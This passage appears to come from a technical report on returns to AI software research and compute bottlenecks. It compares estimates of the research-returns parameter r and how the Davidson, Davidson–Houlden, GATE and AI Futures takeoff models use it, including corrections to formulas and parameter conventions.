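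The table collects the main estimates, using Tadepalli's figures for Ho and Whitfill's intervals and for the Stockfish interval.

| Source | Software | Central r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues, 2024 | Chess engine | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Erdil and colleagues, 2024 | Image recognition | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Ho and Whitfill, 2025 | Image recognition | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill, 2025 | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
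| Forethought, 2025 | AI software, before the hardware adjustment | none | 1 to 4 |
| Davidson and Houlden, 2025 | AI software, adjusted | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Tadepalli, 2026 | Language models, mainly running costs | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

Some of these ranges are statistical intervals, while Forethought's is a judgement. Forethought's estimate and Davidson and Houlden's both start from the image-recognition figure of Erdil and colleagues, so their agreement with it is not independent support. In 2026, Cunningham and colleagues also calibrated a return to research, as one of three factors in a broader condition for acceleration.

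### How weaknesses in the input series affect r

**Choosing the series by judgement.** In a fitted model, an input series that has little to do with progress produces a λ near zero, and so a low r. Dividing growth rates does not reveal a poor choice of series, because any two growing series have a ratio. In Tadepalli's calculation, varying staff growth across the range he considers plausible moves r from 0.8 to 1.4 with the efficiency figure unchanged.

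People often join a field because it is doing well, which makes the added researchers look more productive than they are. Suppose a discovery doubles the pace of progress at any given staffing level, and the excitement then doubles the staff. If the true λ is 0.5, the pace rises by a factor of 2 × 1.41, or 2.83. An analyst who credits all of this to the extra staff will estimate λ at 1.5. With β unchanged, the estimate of r will be three times its true value.

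The bias can also make λ look too small. If managers add researchers when progress stalls, large teams will coincide with slow progress. Erdil and colleagues raise a similar problem for Stockfish, whose developers may have run more tests when improvement seemed within reach. Economists usually correct for this kind of bias with an instrument, a variable that affects progress only by changing research input, but Erdil and colleagues could not find a suitable one.

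A new field may grow from a handful of specialists to a large community in a few years while drawing on ideas from older fields. Suppose a field grows from 10 to 1,000 specialists in ten years, and its software efficiency doubles seven times. Counting only the specialists, research input doubled 6.6 times and r is about 1.05. If 1,000 people in neighbouring fields each contributed as much as a specialist throughout, total input rose from 1,010 to 2,000, or about one doubling, and r is about 7.

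Differences in how quickly the fields grew may explain some of the gap in r between the four fields that Erdil and colleagues studied. Image recognition improved much faster than SAT solvers, yet its r is less than half as large. The number of people publishing on deep learning for vision multiplied from a small base, while the older SAT field grew slowly.

Staff counts may understate recent growth in research input because they leave out work done by AI. Chan and colleagues report that the share of Anthropic's approved code written by AI systems rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80 percent in May 2026. Code is only part of research, and the effect on total research input is unknown. But if AI help had doubled the effective input per employee over three years, Tadepalli's figures would give an r of 0.84 instead of 1.07.

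## Splitting research input into labour and compute

Historical estimates of r come from years in which AI companies also bought many more chips for experiments, whereas the feedback loop adds AI researchers while the number of chips stays fixed. If the extra chips produced part of the past progress, an r estimated from those years overstates what extra researchers could achieve without more chips.

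Correcting for this means splitting research input, I, into labour, L, and experimental compute, K. Labour is the thinking that researchers do, whether they are people or AI systems. Experimental compute is the computing power used to run their experiments.

### The labour share

The simplest way to combine the two is a form that economists call Cobb-Douglas:

I = K^(1−s) L^s

The exponent s here is labour's share of research input, whereas earlier s stood for the share of research done by AI. If s is one third, doubling labour alone raises research input by 26 percent, while doubling both inputs doubles it.

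With full automation and fixed chips, L is proportional to A and K is constant, so research input is proportional to A^s. The threshold of 1/m derived earlier, for research input proportional to A^m, therefore applies with m equal to s. Progress speeds up if:

s × r > 1

If labour's share is one half, r has to exceed 2, and if it is one third, r has to exceed 3.

The r in this condition has to count both inputs. On a balanced growth path, research input grows at s times the growth rate of labour plus 1 − s times the growth rate of compute. Dividing the growth of A by that sum gives r, and multiplying by s gives the value to compare with 1:

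s × r = (growth of A) / [growth of L + ((1 − s)/s) × growth of K]

An analyst can estimate s from a research budget. Cunningham and colleagues show that if a company spends its money as productively as possible, each input's share of spending equals its elasticity. Suppose the company spends $67 of every $100 on compute and the rest on labour. One percent more compute then costs 67 cents and one percent more labour costs 33 cents. At the best allocation, an extra cent buys the same amount of research from either input, so the extra compute adds about twice as much as the extra labour. If the company allocates its budget badly, the shares reflect only its managers' beliefs about the two inputs.

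### Ho and Whitfill's calculation

Ho and Whitfill applied this method to OpenAI's spending and staff after the release of ChatGPT. They express growth in natural logarithms, so a rate of 0.69 a year means one doubling a year.

| Quantity | Log growth a year | Yearly multiple |
|---|---|---|
| Experimental compute | 1.3 | 3.7 |
| Staff | 0.85 | 2.3 |
| Software efficiency | 1.1 | 3.0 |

OpenAI's 2024 budget included about $700 million for salaries and $1 billion for research compute, so compute made up 59 percent of the two combined. Ho and Whitfill get about 75 percent when they count only research staff, add pay in shares and use a broader definition of research. They settle on 67 percent, which leaves one third for labour.

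| What the calculation counts | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Labour only | 1.1 / 0.85 | 1.29 |
| Labour and compute | 1.1 / 1.15 | 0.96 |
| The loop with fixed chips, s × r | 0.96 × 1/3 | 0.32 |

The first result is above the threshold and the last is far below it, although both come from the same data. With these inputs, s × r would reach 1 only if software efficiency grew by a factor of about 30 a year instead of 3.

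Uncertainty in the budget share doesn't change this conclusion. A labour share of 41 percent gives a result of 0.40, and 25 percent gives 0.23. Labour's share would have to be about 84 percent for the result to reach 1.

Ho and Whitfill make the same correction to their other estimates, which use counts of published papers as research input. Dividing by three lowers their central r from 1.89 to 0.63 for language models and from 1.26 to 0.42 for image recognition. Tadepalli obtained his r of 1.07 from staff growth alone, and he says his model leaves out bottlenecks in experimental compute. Adding Ho and Whitfill's compute growth and labour share would lower his r to about 0.27.

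Eth and Davidson's Forethought estimate halves r to allow for fixed hardware, a milder correction equivalent to a labour share of one half.

Two of the upward adjustments discussed earlier could still change the result. If each doubling of training efficiency adds two doublings of AI labour, s × r doubles to 0.64. If better prompting, tools and fine-tuning also double the measured rate of software progress, it doubles again to 1.28. On these figures, the loop passes the threshold only if both adjustments are near their full size.

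### When compute limits research

In the Cobb-Douglas form, labour's share stays the same however many researchers a company adds. A more general form lets the share change:

I = [(1 − a) K^ρ + a L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here a is labour's share when both inputs are at today's levels, which are set to 1. The parameter ρ determines how easily one input can replace the other. Economists usually express this as the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ), which is the percentage by which a company raises its ratio of compute to labour when labour becomes 1 percent more expensive relative to compute. The inputs are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. Cobb-Douglas is the case σ = 1, or ρ = 0.

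When ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks towards zero as labour grows, so research input cannot exceed (1 − a)^(1/ρ) times its present level unless the company adds compute. With a = 0.5 and ρ = −0.2, the cap is 32 times the present level. Near the cap, more AI researchers add almost nothing to research input, and progress slows for any β above 0, as it does with a constant number of human researchers.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* by Whitfill and Wu gives the long-run condition for each case. Their γ is compute's share, so labour's share s equals 1 − γ.

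| Elasticity of substitution | Whitfill and Wu's condition | Same condition with β |
|---|---|---|
| σ below 1 | φ > 1 | β < 0 |
| σ = 1 | φ + (1 − γ)λ > 1 | sλ > β |
| σ above 1 | φ + λ > 1 | λ > β |

The condition s × r > 1 still holds at each moment if s is labour's share at that moment. When the inputs are complements, the share falls as AI labour grows, so the required r keeps rising. With a = 0.5:

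| AI labour, relative to today | Research input if ρ = 0 | Research input if ρ = −0.2 | Labour's share if ρ = −0.2 | r needed if ρ = −0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 2 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 2.8 | 39% | 2.6 |
| 1,000 | 32 | 10 | 20% | 5 |
| 100,000 | 316 | 20 | 9% | 11 |

Suppose r is 3, λ is 1 and AI labour starts at today's level. With ρ = −0.2, progress speeds up until AI labour has grown 32-fold and labour's share has fallen to one third. Software is then improving only about a third faster than at the start, and progress slows from there. With ρ = 0 and the same r, the same growth in AI labour would leave software improving 78 percent faster than at the start, and progress would still be accelerating.

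### Evidence from four AI companies

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They compared each company's research compute per employee with the price of labour relative to compute. If companies respond to cheaper chips by using far more compute per employee, the two inputs are substitutes.

The data consist of 27 observations, each for one company in one year. Staff numbers come from PitchBook, a business data provider, and compute prices from the cost of renting chips. Whitfill and Wu filled gaps in the wage data with job adverts and salary websites. They had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always one third of training compute, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024.

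They fitted two versions of the model. In one, research depends on labour and raw compute. In the other, it depends on labour and the number of experiments a company can run near the scale of its largest AI model. As that AI model grows, each such experiment needs more compute.

| Sample or method | σ, raw compute | σ, near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| Data from 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
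| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Local wages as an instrument | 2.77 | 0.13 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |

The main estimates imply opposite answers to the feedback question. With σ = 2.58, labour's share rises towards 1 as AI researchers multiply, and r only has to exceed 1 in the long run. Acceleration might not begin at once. If labour's share starts at one third and r is 1.25, AI labour has to grow about 30-fold before s × r passes 1. With σ near 0, extra researchers achieve nothing without more near-frontier experiments. (A negative σ is impossible in the model, but −0.10 is statistically indistinguishable from zero.)

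The two versions give different results because the price of compute fell steeply relative to wages while the price of a near-frontier experiment rose. Over the same period, the share of spending that went to wages fell, so the share that went to compute rose. If compute and labour were complements, compute's share should have fallen as it became cheaper, so the raw-compute version implies that they are substitutes. In the other version, the share spent on near-frontier experiments rose as they became more expensive, which implies that experiments and labour are complements.

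Whitfill and Wu say that the data for the raw-compute version are somewhat better. But if that model were right, adding training compute to the regression should not have changed the estimate of σ, and the estimate changed completely.

The near-frontier version also has a serious weakness. Research compute is always one third of training compute in the data, so the number of near-frontier experiments is constant by assumption, which Whitfill and Wu warn could make the estimate badly wrong. This version also puts training compute on both sides of the regression, which helps explain why the model accounts for 98 percent of the variation.

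An error in the one-third ratio would not matter if the true ratio had stayed constant, because the estimate depends only on changes. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different split for OpenAI in 2024, with about 90 percent of research and development compute going to experiments and 10 percent to final training runs. The two sources may define research compute differently. Nobody has published a series that shows whether the ratio has changed.

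The raw-compute result is also less secure than Whitfill and Wu suggest. They describe the results of all their checks as qualitatively similar, but one check gives σ = 0.89, which makes compute and labour complements. That value still limits research input much less than σ = 0 would, capping it at about 30 times today's level if labour's share is one third and at more than 300 times if it is one half.

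A randomised experiment that gave research teams different amounts of labour and compute would be more informative. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a cheaper test, in which managers estimate how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

### Davidson's case for weaker bottlenecks

Epoch AI has argued that a feedback loop with fixed chips could stop early, citing an estimate of σ = 0.7 for American manufacturing. That corresponds to ρ = −0.4, which caps the pace of progress at about six times today's when a = 0.5. Davidson replies in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He accepts that economic estimates of ρ, which run from −1.2 to −0.15, imply maximum speeds of only 2 to 100 times today's, but he thinks the estimates overstate the bottleneck in AI research.

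Studies of ρ often use data in which the ratio of labour to capital varies only about twofold, while automation could raise AI labour by several orders of magnitude. This makes any extrapolation unreliable, but it doesn't imply that the true ρ is higher or lower. The studies also measure the effect of more workers, not of smarter or faster ones. Better judgement about which experiments to run could partly replace compute, which is a reason to expect a higher ρ.

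Inputs replace one another more easily over time, so long-run estimates of ρ are closer to zero, perhaps because companies eventually find production methods that suit whatever they have in abundance. Davidson argues that fast AI researchers could reorganise their work in days or weeks. Even if he is right and ρ is zero (the Cobb-Douglas case), s × r still has to exceed 1. Ho and Whitfill's figures don't meet that condition, even without a cap on research input. Davidson thinks returns are comfortably high enough when ρ is zero, so the disagreement in this case is over r and labour's share.

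**The maximum speeds seem too low.** Davidson asks how much faster software would improve if companies had unlimited superintelligent researchers and today's chips. Such researchers could run smaller experiments, stop failing ones early and optimise every part of the software. He finds a limit below 10 times today's pace implausible and one below 30 somewhat implausible, and concludes that ρ most likely lies between −0.2 and 0. He bases this on his own reasoning and conversations with AI researchers, and acknowledges that a sceptic could accept a low limit.

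His range also assumes a labour share of one half. With a share of one third, a ρ of −0.2 caps research input at under 8 times today's level, and a cap of 30 times requires a ρ of about −0.12. These caps on research input equal caps on the pace of progress only if λ is 1. If λ is 0.5, a 32-fold rise in research input makes progress less than six times faster.

When algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. Labour and effective compute then both grow with A. Doubling both doubles research input whatever the value of ρ, so the cap disappears and the condition returns to r > 1.

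If the feedback loop includes this gain, the historical record must include it too. With Ho and Whitfill's figures, effective experimental compute grew by 1.3 + 1.1 = 2.4 a year and research input by 1.88, so r is about 0.58, which is higher than 0.32 but still below the threshold. In the Cobb-Douglas case the two methods always agree about which side of the threshold the loop is on, because β includes the benefit of experiments needing less compute in one method and excludes it in the other. The gain can change the answer only when the inputs are complements.

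Whitfill and Wu point out that if research needs near-frontier experiments, better algorithms would not increase the number that can be run, because they raise the effective compute of experiments and of the largest training run in the same proportion. Davidson answers that researchers may be able to extrapolate from ever smaller experiments. He adds that algorithmic progress has not slowed over the past ten years, even though the world's capacity for near-frontier experiments fell as the largest training runs grew faster than the total supply of chips.

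That history is weaker evidence than it looks because the number of researchers rose quickly over the same years, which may have hidden the effect of fewer large experiments. Larger training runs may also have produced some of the progress that analysts credit to algorithms.

Companies might improve AI by several routes, such as better tools, better experimental design or data that AI systems generate themselves. Davidson argues that the acceleration would stop only if compute limited every route, since companies would switch to whichever it limited least. He does not estimate how much progress any one route could deliver.

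Davidson puts the chance of a software intelligence explosion despite compute bottlenecks at 10 to 40 percent. He defines such an explosion as effective training compute growing at least 100,000-fold within a year without more hardware. He argues that values of ρ between −0.2 and 0 make little difference while AI labour is 10 to 1,000 times the human contribution. In the table above, research input at 1,000 times today's labour is 10 with ρ = −0.2 and 32 with ρ = 0. With ρ = −0.2, progress would still be much faster than today, but the r needed for it to keep accelerating would have risen from 2 to 5.

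### Gains that depend on scale

All these calculations treat software efficiency as a multiplier that applies equally to small and large training runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption for language models. An earlier study had estimated that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given performance by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023.

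Gundlach and colleagues trained small models and removed or replaced one innovation at a time, measuring how much more compute the model needed to reach the same performance. Together, the innovations they tested cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.9, while multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7. Adding published estimates for other innovations, such as better data, brought the total to about 76.

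Today's language models use the Transformer design, which replaced an older type of network called an LSTM. In tests of how different designs improve with more compute, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. By contrast, most changes to the Transformer since 2017 saved about the same proportion of compute at every scale tested.

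Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate to the training runs of 2023 and estimate a 3,360-fold total gain. The move from LSTMs to Transformers accounts for a factor of 352, and a better division of compute between model size and data accounts for a factor of 3.7. Together, these two scale-dependent changes make up 88 percent of the gain on a logarithmic scale.

The extrapolation is long, since the largest Transformer in the experiments had about 29 million parameters. The result is also sensitive to how well LSTMs improve with scale, which few researchers have studied. The experiments leave out changes in data and developments after 2023. The measured gap between small and larger models is firmer evidence than the figure of 3,360.

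Scale dependence affects r because part of the measured growth in A may come from larger training runs. Cunningham and colleagues summarise progress as 1.5 times a year at small scale and 2.5 times at the frontier. Dividing these growth rates by Ho and Whitfill's staff growth gives an r of 0.48 or 1.08. With compute included, s × r is 0.12 or 0.27. Neither rate fits the feedback loop exactly, since a company with fixed chips would already work at large scale but could not increase that scale.

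The measured rate also depends on the baseline algorithm. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger Transformers with one added efficiency technique. The efficiency of these models relative to LSTMs grows 63 percent a year, but their advantage over ordinary Transformers stays at a constant factor of two. Dividing these growth rates by staff growth would give an r of about 0.57 with the LSTM baseline and 0 with the Transformer baseline.

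These experiments partly support Davidson's claim that researchers can learn from small trials. Most of the individual innovations would have looked just as useful in a small experiment. But the most valuable changes showed much of their benefit only at large scale, so researchers limited to small runs could underrate the next such change.

### A model in which better algorithms stop helping

Cunningham and colleagues use two equations to show how far scale dependence could alter the feedback loop. The usual approach defines AI capability, C, as algorithmic efficiency times training compute, T:

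C = A × T

Doubling A then has the same effect as doubling T, with no limit. In their extreme alternative, a company can use better algorithms only if it has enough compute for them:

C = min(A, T) × T

If T is fixed at 100, raising A from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000. Raising A further to 1,000 adds nothing, because min(A, T) is still 100. Capability can never exceed T², so if AI research labour depends on capability, it stops growing once A passes T. The growth rate of A then falls for any β above 0, even if r was well above 1 at first.

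The same equation shows how historical data could lead analysts to overestimate r. They usually calculate A as C/T. If algorithms are already ahead of the available compute, C equals T², so C/T equals T. A company that quadrupled its training compute every year would then appear to quadruple its software efficiency, even if its researchers discovered nothing. Dividing this apparent growth by the growth of its research staff would give a high r.

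Cunningham and colleagues also offer a more optimistic explanation of the evidence. Researchers may have favoured algorithms that work best at large scale because their companies kept buying more compute. With a fixed number of chips, they would have a reason to look for algorithms that make better use of small training runs, as academic laboratories already do. Acceleration could then continue, but its speed would depend on the returns to this kind of research. The leading companies have had little reason to pursue it, so their past growth rates are a poor guide to its r.

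## Takeoff models that take r as a parameter

Whether progress accelerates depends on r, but how fast it gets also depends on where it starts and how far it can go. Several researchers have built simulations that combine these factors. Four of the simulations use a version of Jones's law: Tom Davidson's 2023 model, the 2025 model by Davidson and Houlden, Epoch AI's GATE, and the AI Futures Model. They count research input differently, so the same value of r can mean acceleration in one model and a slowdown in another.

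### Davidson's 2023 model

In Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* (2023), "takeoff" usually means the time between AI that could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks and AI that could automate all of them. Davidson measures training runs in 2020-FLOP, the number of computing operations that would have given the same result with 2020 algorithms. His software multiplier, which corresponds to A, is the number of 2020-FLOP that one actual operation is worth.

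In one worked example, spending on training grows at 30 percent a year, and computing power per dollar and the software multiplier each grow at 40 percent. These continuous rates add up to 110 percent, so a millionfold increase in 2020-FLOP takes about 13 years. If AI systems doubled the software rate to 80 percent and kept it there, the same increase would take about nine years.

In the full simulation, the rate of software progress depends on research. The *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* lists separate production functions for goods and services, hardware research and software research. Each combines capital, labour and effective compute with a constant elasticity of substitution. The output of the software function is research input, I.

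Davidson then relates software to cumulative input. Each doubling of the total brings a fixed number of doublings of software, and a penalty reduces the value of research done in parallel. Call that number x. If the penalty applies to each moment's research before it joins the total, the rule is:

A is proportional to (sum of I^λ)^x

This solves Jones's law when software starts from a negligible level, so x = 1/β and r = λx.

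Under this rule, x equals r only if there is no penalty. Suppose a user enters the historical ratio of growth rates, say 1.25, as x and sets λ to 0.5. The model then has a β of 0.8 and an r of 0.625, so research slows down when it should accelerate. The correct entry is x = 2.5. If the model instead raises the weighted sum to the power 1/λ before applying the returns, x equals r and 1.25 is correct. Anyone changing the parameters has to check whether the returns figure already includes the penalty.

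The model has no fixed threshold at r = 1, because chips, investment and the share of automated tasks all change during the simulation. Software progress can accelerate with r below 1 while the other inputs grow. The report's abstract, as published by the funder Open Philanthropy, gives a best guess that going from 20 to 100 percent automation takes 10,000 times more effective compute. At the example's growth rate of 110 percent a year, that increase would take about 8.4 years. The model's median is 3.6 years, because investment rises and AI systems do part of the research along the way.

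### Davidson and Houlden's update rule

Davidson and Houlden hold the number of chips fixed and start their simulation when AI systems take over all AI research. They write software efficiency as S:

rate of change of S = a R^λ S^(1−β)

R = (bL)^α (cC)^(1−α)

L = dS

R is research input, measured as a rate at one moment and not as a running total. L is cognitive labour, C is compute for experiments, and a, b, c and d are constants. The exponents λ and β are those in Jones's law, and α is labour's share of research input.

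Their appendix derives the update rule in three steps. Putting the second and third equations into the first and dividing by S makes the growth rate of S proportional to S^(λα−β). The doubling time is log 2 divided by the growth rate, so each doubling of S multiplies the doubling time by 2^(β−λα). They then define two new parameters:

p = λα

r_cog = λα/β

Since β = p/r_cog, the exponent β − λα equals p(1/r_cog − 1), and the rule becomes:

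next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(p(1/r_cog − 1))

The algebra is correct and gives the same doubling-time formula as for fixed chips and labour alone, with p in place of λ and r_cog in place of r. The threshold for r_cog is 1, because r_cog already includes labour's share. Multiplying it by that share again would correct for compute twice.

Davidson and Houlden's median values are α = 0.5, λ = 0.6 and β = 0.25, which give p = 0.3 and r_cog = 1.2. The r that counts both labour and compute is λ/β, or 2.4. This 2.4 corresponds to Ho and Whitfill's estimate of 0.96, and the 1.2 corresponds to their 0.32. A fair comparison also has to allow for Davidson and Houlden's broader unit of software, which counts gains in capability.

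One formula needs correcting before anyone codes it. In the variant where developers must also shorten training runs, the steps of the derivation use p, but the final exponent has λ instead:

λ(1/r_cog − 1) / (1 + |λ(1/r_cog − 1)|)

With the median values, the correct exponent is −0.048, but the printed one works out to −0.091, which would make progress accelerate almost twice as much per doubling.

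#### What r_cog measures

Davidson and Houlden define r_cog both by doublings of cumulative cognitive input and by a ratio of growth rates. The two definitions agree if labour has grown exponentially for a long time, but they equal λα/β only if experimental compute has not also grown.

In practice, compute has grown quickly. If α is 0.5 and compute grows as fast as staff, the earlier formula for s × r gives a measured ratio of twice r_cog. With Ho and Whitfill's growth rates for OpenAI, the ratio is about 2.5 times r_cog.

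Davidson and Houlden start from Epoch AI's estimate for image recognition and adjust it in steps:

| Adjustment | Change | r_cog afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Image-recognition estimate | – | 1.4 |
| Efficient training also buys more capable models | × 2 | 2.8 |
| Fine-tuning, prompting and tools | × 1.45 | about 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | × 0.75 | about 3 |
| Hardware scale stops growing | × 9/16 | about 1.7 |
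| Returns worsen before full automation | − 0.5 | about 1.2 |

They cut the estimate by only a quarter to account for experimental compute, because they reason that the number of near-frontier experiments hasn't been growing. Their own law implies a much larger cut if compute and labour have equal shares. They then cut the estimate again for algorithms that work only on larger hardware. Together the two cuts reduce it by a factor of about 2.4, which is close to the 2.5 from Ho and Whitfill's growth rates, though partly by luck.

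In an appendix, they leave out capability gains and count only lower running costs. This gives an r_cog of about 1 to 2, so they still think it fairly likely that r_cog exceeds 1.

#### The distribution and what it does to the forecast

They give r_cog a log-uniform distribution from 0.4 to 3.6, so a value between 0.5 and 1 is as likely as one between 1 and 2. Their "probably (~60%)" for acceleration comes from the 58 percent of this distribution that lies above 1. That share follows from the chosen bounds, and lowering both by a third would reduce it to 40 percent.

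The simulation draws p separately, also log-uniformly, from 0.15 to 0.6. One objection is that p and r_cog both contain λα, so drawing them independently makes β vary with p. Davidson and Houlden reply that their evidence bears on the ratio r_cog, so if λα turns out to be high, β must be high too. This reply is sound for a field in steady growth, where data identify only the ratio.

r_cog matters less to the headline forecast than it might seem. With r_cog = 1.2 and p = 0.3, each doubling takes only 3.4 percent less time than the last, so the pace would need 20 doublings to double. It doesn't get that far in the median case. Davidson and Houlden lower r_cog as software approaches its ceiling, and on their median of 11 orders of magnitude it falls to 1 after about 1.8.

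Most of the speed comes from the initial jump at full automation, defined as replacing each researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast. The model assumes that software, measured in equally useful copies, had been doubling every three months, and that full automation speeds this up 2- to 32-fold, with a median of 8. At the median, the doubling time starts at about 11 days. If it stayed there for a year, software would double 32 times, which is eight years of software progress at the old pace. The model attributes half of recent AI progress to software, so this equals four years of overall progress.

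They estimate about a 60 percent chance of compressing at least three years of progress into one. The median case could compress more than three years without any acceleration after the jump. They give about a 20 percent chance of compressing ten years, which depends much more on a high r_cog and a distant ceiling.

Their own law gives one estimate of the jump. Thirty times as many researchers raise the pace by a factor of 30^0.3, or 2.8, and thirty times the speed raises it by a factor of 30^0.5, or 5.5. The first exponent is smaller because the parallel penalty applies to extra researchers but not to faster thinking. Together, the two changes raise the pace by a factor of about 15. The feedback loop doesn't distinguish between them, since it converts every gain into an equivalent number of parallel copies.

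A variant in which AI takes over research gradually starts with r_cog at a median of 1.7 and a range of 0.57 to 5.1. It drops the final deduction because the simulation already includes the progress that would use up the easy gains. The chance of ten years of progress in one year rises to 32 percent.

### GATE

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) describes a simulation of a whole economy. A planner divides output between consumption, chips, other capital, and research on hardware and software. The software equation is:

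growth of S = θ_S S^(−φ_S) I^(λ_S)

S is software efficiency relative to the start of 2025, and I is yearly inflation-adjusted spending on software research. The left side of the equation is a growth rate, so φ_S is β, and Jones's φ is 1 − φ_S. The default φ_S is 0.32, which makes Jones's φ 0.68. Mistaking 0.32 for Jones's φ would give a β of 0.68 and, with λ = 0.4, an r of 0.59 instead of 1.25.

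#### Why 0.14 divided by 0.32 isn't 1.25

Epoch AI describes returns to research as λ_S/φ_S and cites estimates of about 1.25 for software. Its defaults are φ_S = 0.4/1.25 = 0.32 and λ_S = 0.14, which give a ratio of about 0.44.

The 0.4 and the 0.14 are different quantities. The 0.4 is the exponent on research labour, which Epoch AI takes from the Stockfish fit. To turn it into an exponent on spending, Epoch AI multiplies it by 0.35, the percentage by which research labour rises when spending rises 1 percent. That gives 0.14. φ_S needs no such conversion, because it describes how software's level affects progress whatever the unit of input. Both ratios are right for their own input:

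- Each doubling of research labour brings 0.4/0.32 = 1.25 doublings of software.
- Each doubling of research spending brings 0.14/0.32 = 0.44 doublings of software.

The gap arises because doubling spending raises labour by only 27 percent. The published value of θ_S, 0.0307, confirms that the exponent on spending is 0.14 rather than 0.4. Epoch AI sets θ_S so that software starts by growing 70 percent a year on $5 billion of spending, and 0.7 × (5 billion)^(−0.14) = 0.0307. With an exponent of 0.4, θ_S would be about 0.00009.

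The appendix to the paper isn't consistent about its defaults, so anyone reproducing the model has to choose:

| Parameter | Appendix text | Parameter table |
|---|---|---|
| λ_S | 0.14 | 0.0625 |
| φ_S | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| θ_S | 0.0307 | 0.0307 |
| Starting research spending | $10 billion in the heading, $5 billion in the calculation | $5 billion |
| Maximum software efficiency | 100,000 | 10,000 |

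The 0.0625 is almost certainly a misplaced lower bound. It is the product of the labour exponent (0.25) and the spending elasticity (0.25) in the text's low case, but the table lists 0.14 as the bottom of the range, which suggests that somebody swapped the two. θ_S is consistent only with 0.14, so that is the value to use.

#### What the threshold becomes

Better software affects research input in GATE only by raising the economy's output, which may lead the planner to spend more on research. If spending stayed constant, the growth rate of software would fall by 20 percent with every doubling, even after AI systems had taken over the research.

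For software to accelerate, spending has to grow more than φ_S/λ_S = 2.3 times as fast as software does. To keep software growing at its initial 70 percent a year, spending would have to rise at a continuous rate of 160 percent, or about fivefold every year. Under the fixed-chips loop, research labour instead grows in proportion to S at no extra cost. With an exponent of 0.4 on labour, the growth rate then rises by about 6 percent with each doubling of S.

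The disputed number is 0.35, which reflects how slowly extra money turns into extra research labour when companies have to hire people. Once money buys AI labour, the elasticity could be much closer to 1, the value Epoch AI uses in its high case. The paper also notes that spending becomes a more natural measure of input as AI takes over research. But a constant λ_S doesn't account for each dollar buying more AI research as software improves, which the fixed-chips loop depends on.

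GATE also multiplies the growth rate by a ceiling term:

(log S_max − log S) / (log S_max − log S(0))

The term is 1 at the start and falls to zero at the maximum. Halfway there in log terms, it cuts growth by half.

### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) predicts when AI will reach a series of milestones, from the full automation of coding to superintelligence. The project defines superintelligence as AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. The model adds up research effort into a research stock and uses an exponent to relate that stock to software efficiency. Its structure resembles that of Davidson's 2023 rule.

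The same conversion applies if effort is already adjusted for duplicated work. If the exponent is x, then β = 1/x and r = λx, so comparing x with 1 would be a mistake whenever λ is below 1.

The model can also drop the assumption that research grows in proportion to software. In a separate analysis by METR, which measures AI capabilities, the fast scenarios reach superintelligence by about mid-2031. The analysis attributes them to full coding automation and superhuman research taste, meaning judgement about which experiments to run. If each 1 percent rise in A improves that judgement enough to add τ percent to research effort, on top of the λ percent from extra copies, acceleration requires λ + τ > β. With λ = 0.5 and β = 0.8, the loop slows down if τ is zero and accelerates if τ exceeds 0.3. No historical estimate of r from human staff includes this effect.

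The December 2025 version predicts full coding automation about three to five years later than the project's previous model did. The project attributes a significant part of the change to a lower estimate of how much AI speeds up research before full automation.

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) cuts the model from 33 parameters to 8, including β, which represents diminishing returns to software improvement. Varying one parameter at a time, METR found that a higher β and slower automation delayed 99 percent automation most. The other parameters had modest effects.

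Its median date for passing 99 percent is late 2032. In most runs, software also becomes at least 1,000 times more efficient by 2035 without full automation. Those runs assume that compute keeps growing at its current rate, which can sustain fast software progress even below the threshold, so they are weak evidence about whether r exceeds 1.

### Converting between the four

In the table, x is the exponent on a running total that already includes the parallel penalty. The "threshold quantity" is the number to compare with 1 when AI labour is proportional to software and chips are fixed.

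| Model | Input | Counted | λ | β | Threshold quantity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Takeoff speeds report* | Capital, labour and effective compute combined | Cumulatively | Parallel penalty | 1/x | λx, times labour's share |
| Davidson and Houlden | AI labour and experimental compute | Yearly | p/α | p/r_cog | r_cog |
| GATE (Epoch AI) | Dollars | Yearly | λ_S/0.35 | φ_S | λ/φ_S, if dollars become labour |
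| AI Futures Project | Research effort | Cumulatively | Penalty within effort | 1/x | λx, plus any gain from taste |

As a test, take λ = 0.5 and β = 0.4, with a first doubling of 12 months and no ceiling. The correct r is 1.25. Each row below starts from those two numbers and follows one model's rule:

| Model and setting | Parameters | Each doubling time, relative to the last | Months for ten doublings |
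|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 rule, labour only | x = 2.5 | 0.93 | 90 |
| AI Futures rule, labour only, no gain from taste | x = 2.5 | 0.93 | 90 |
| Davidson and Houlden's rule, α = 1 | p = 0.5, r_cog = 1.25 | 0.93 | 90 |
| Davidson and Houlden's rule, α = 0.5 | p = 0.25, r_cog = 0.625 | 1.11 | 200 |
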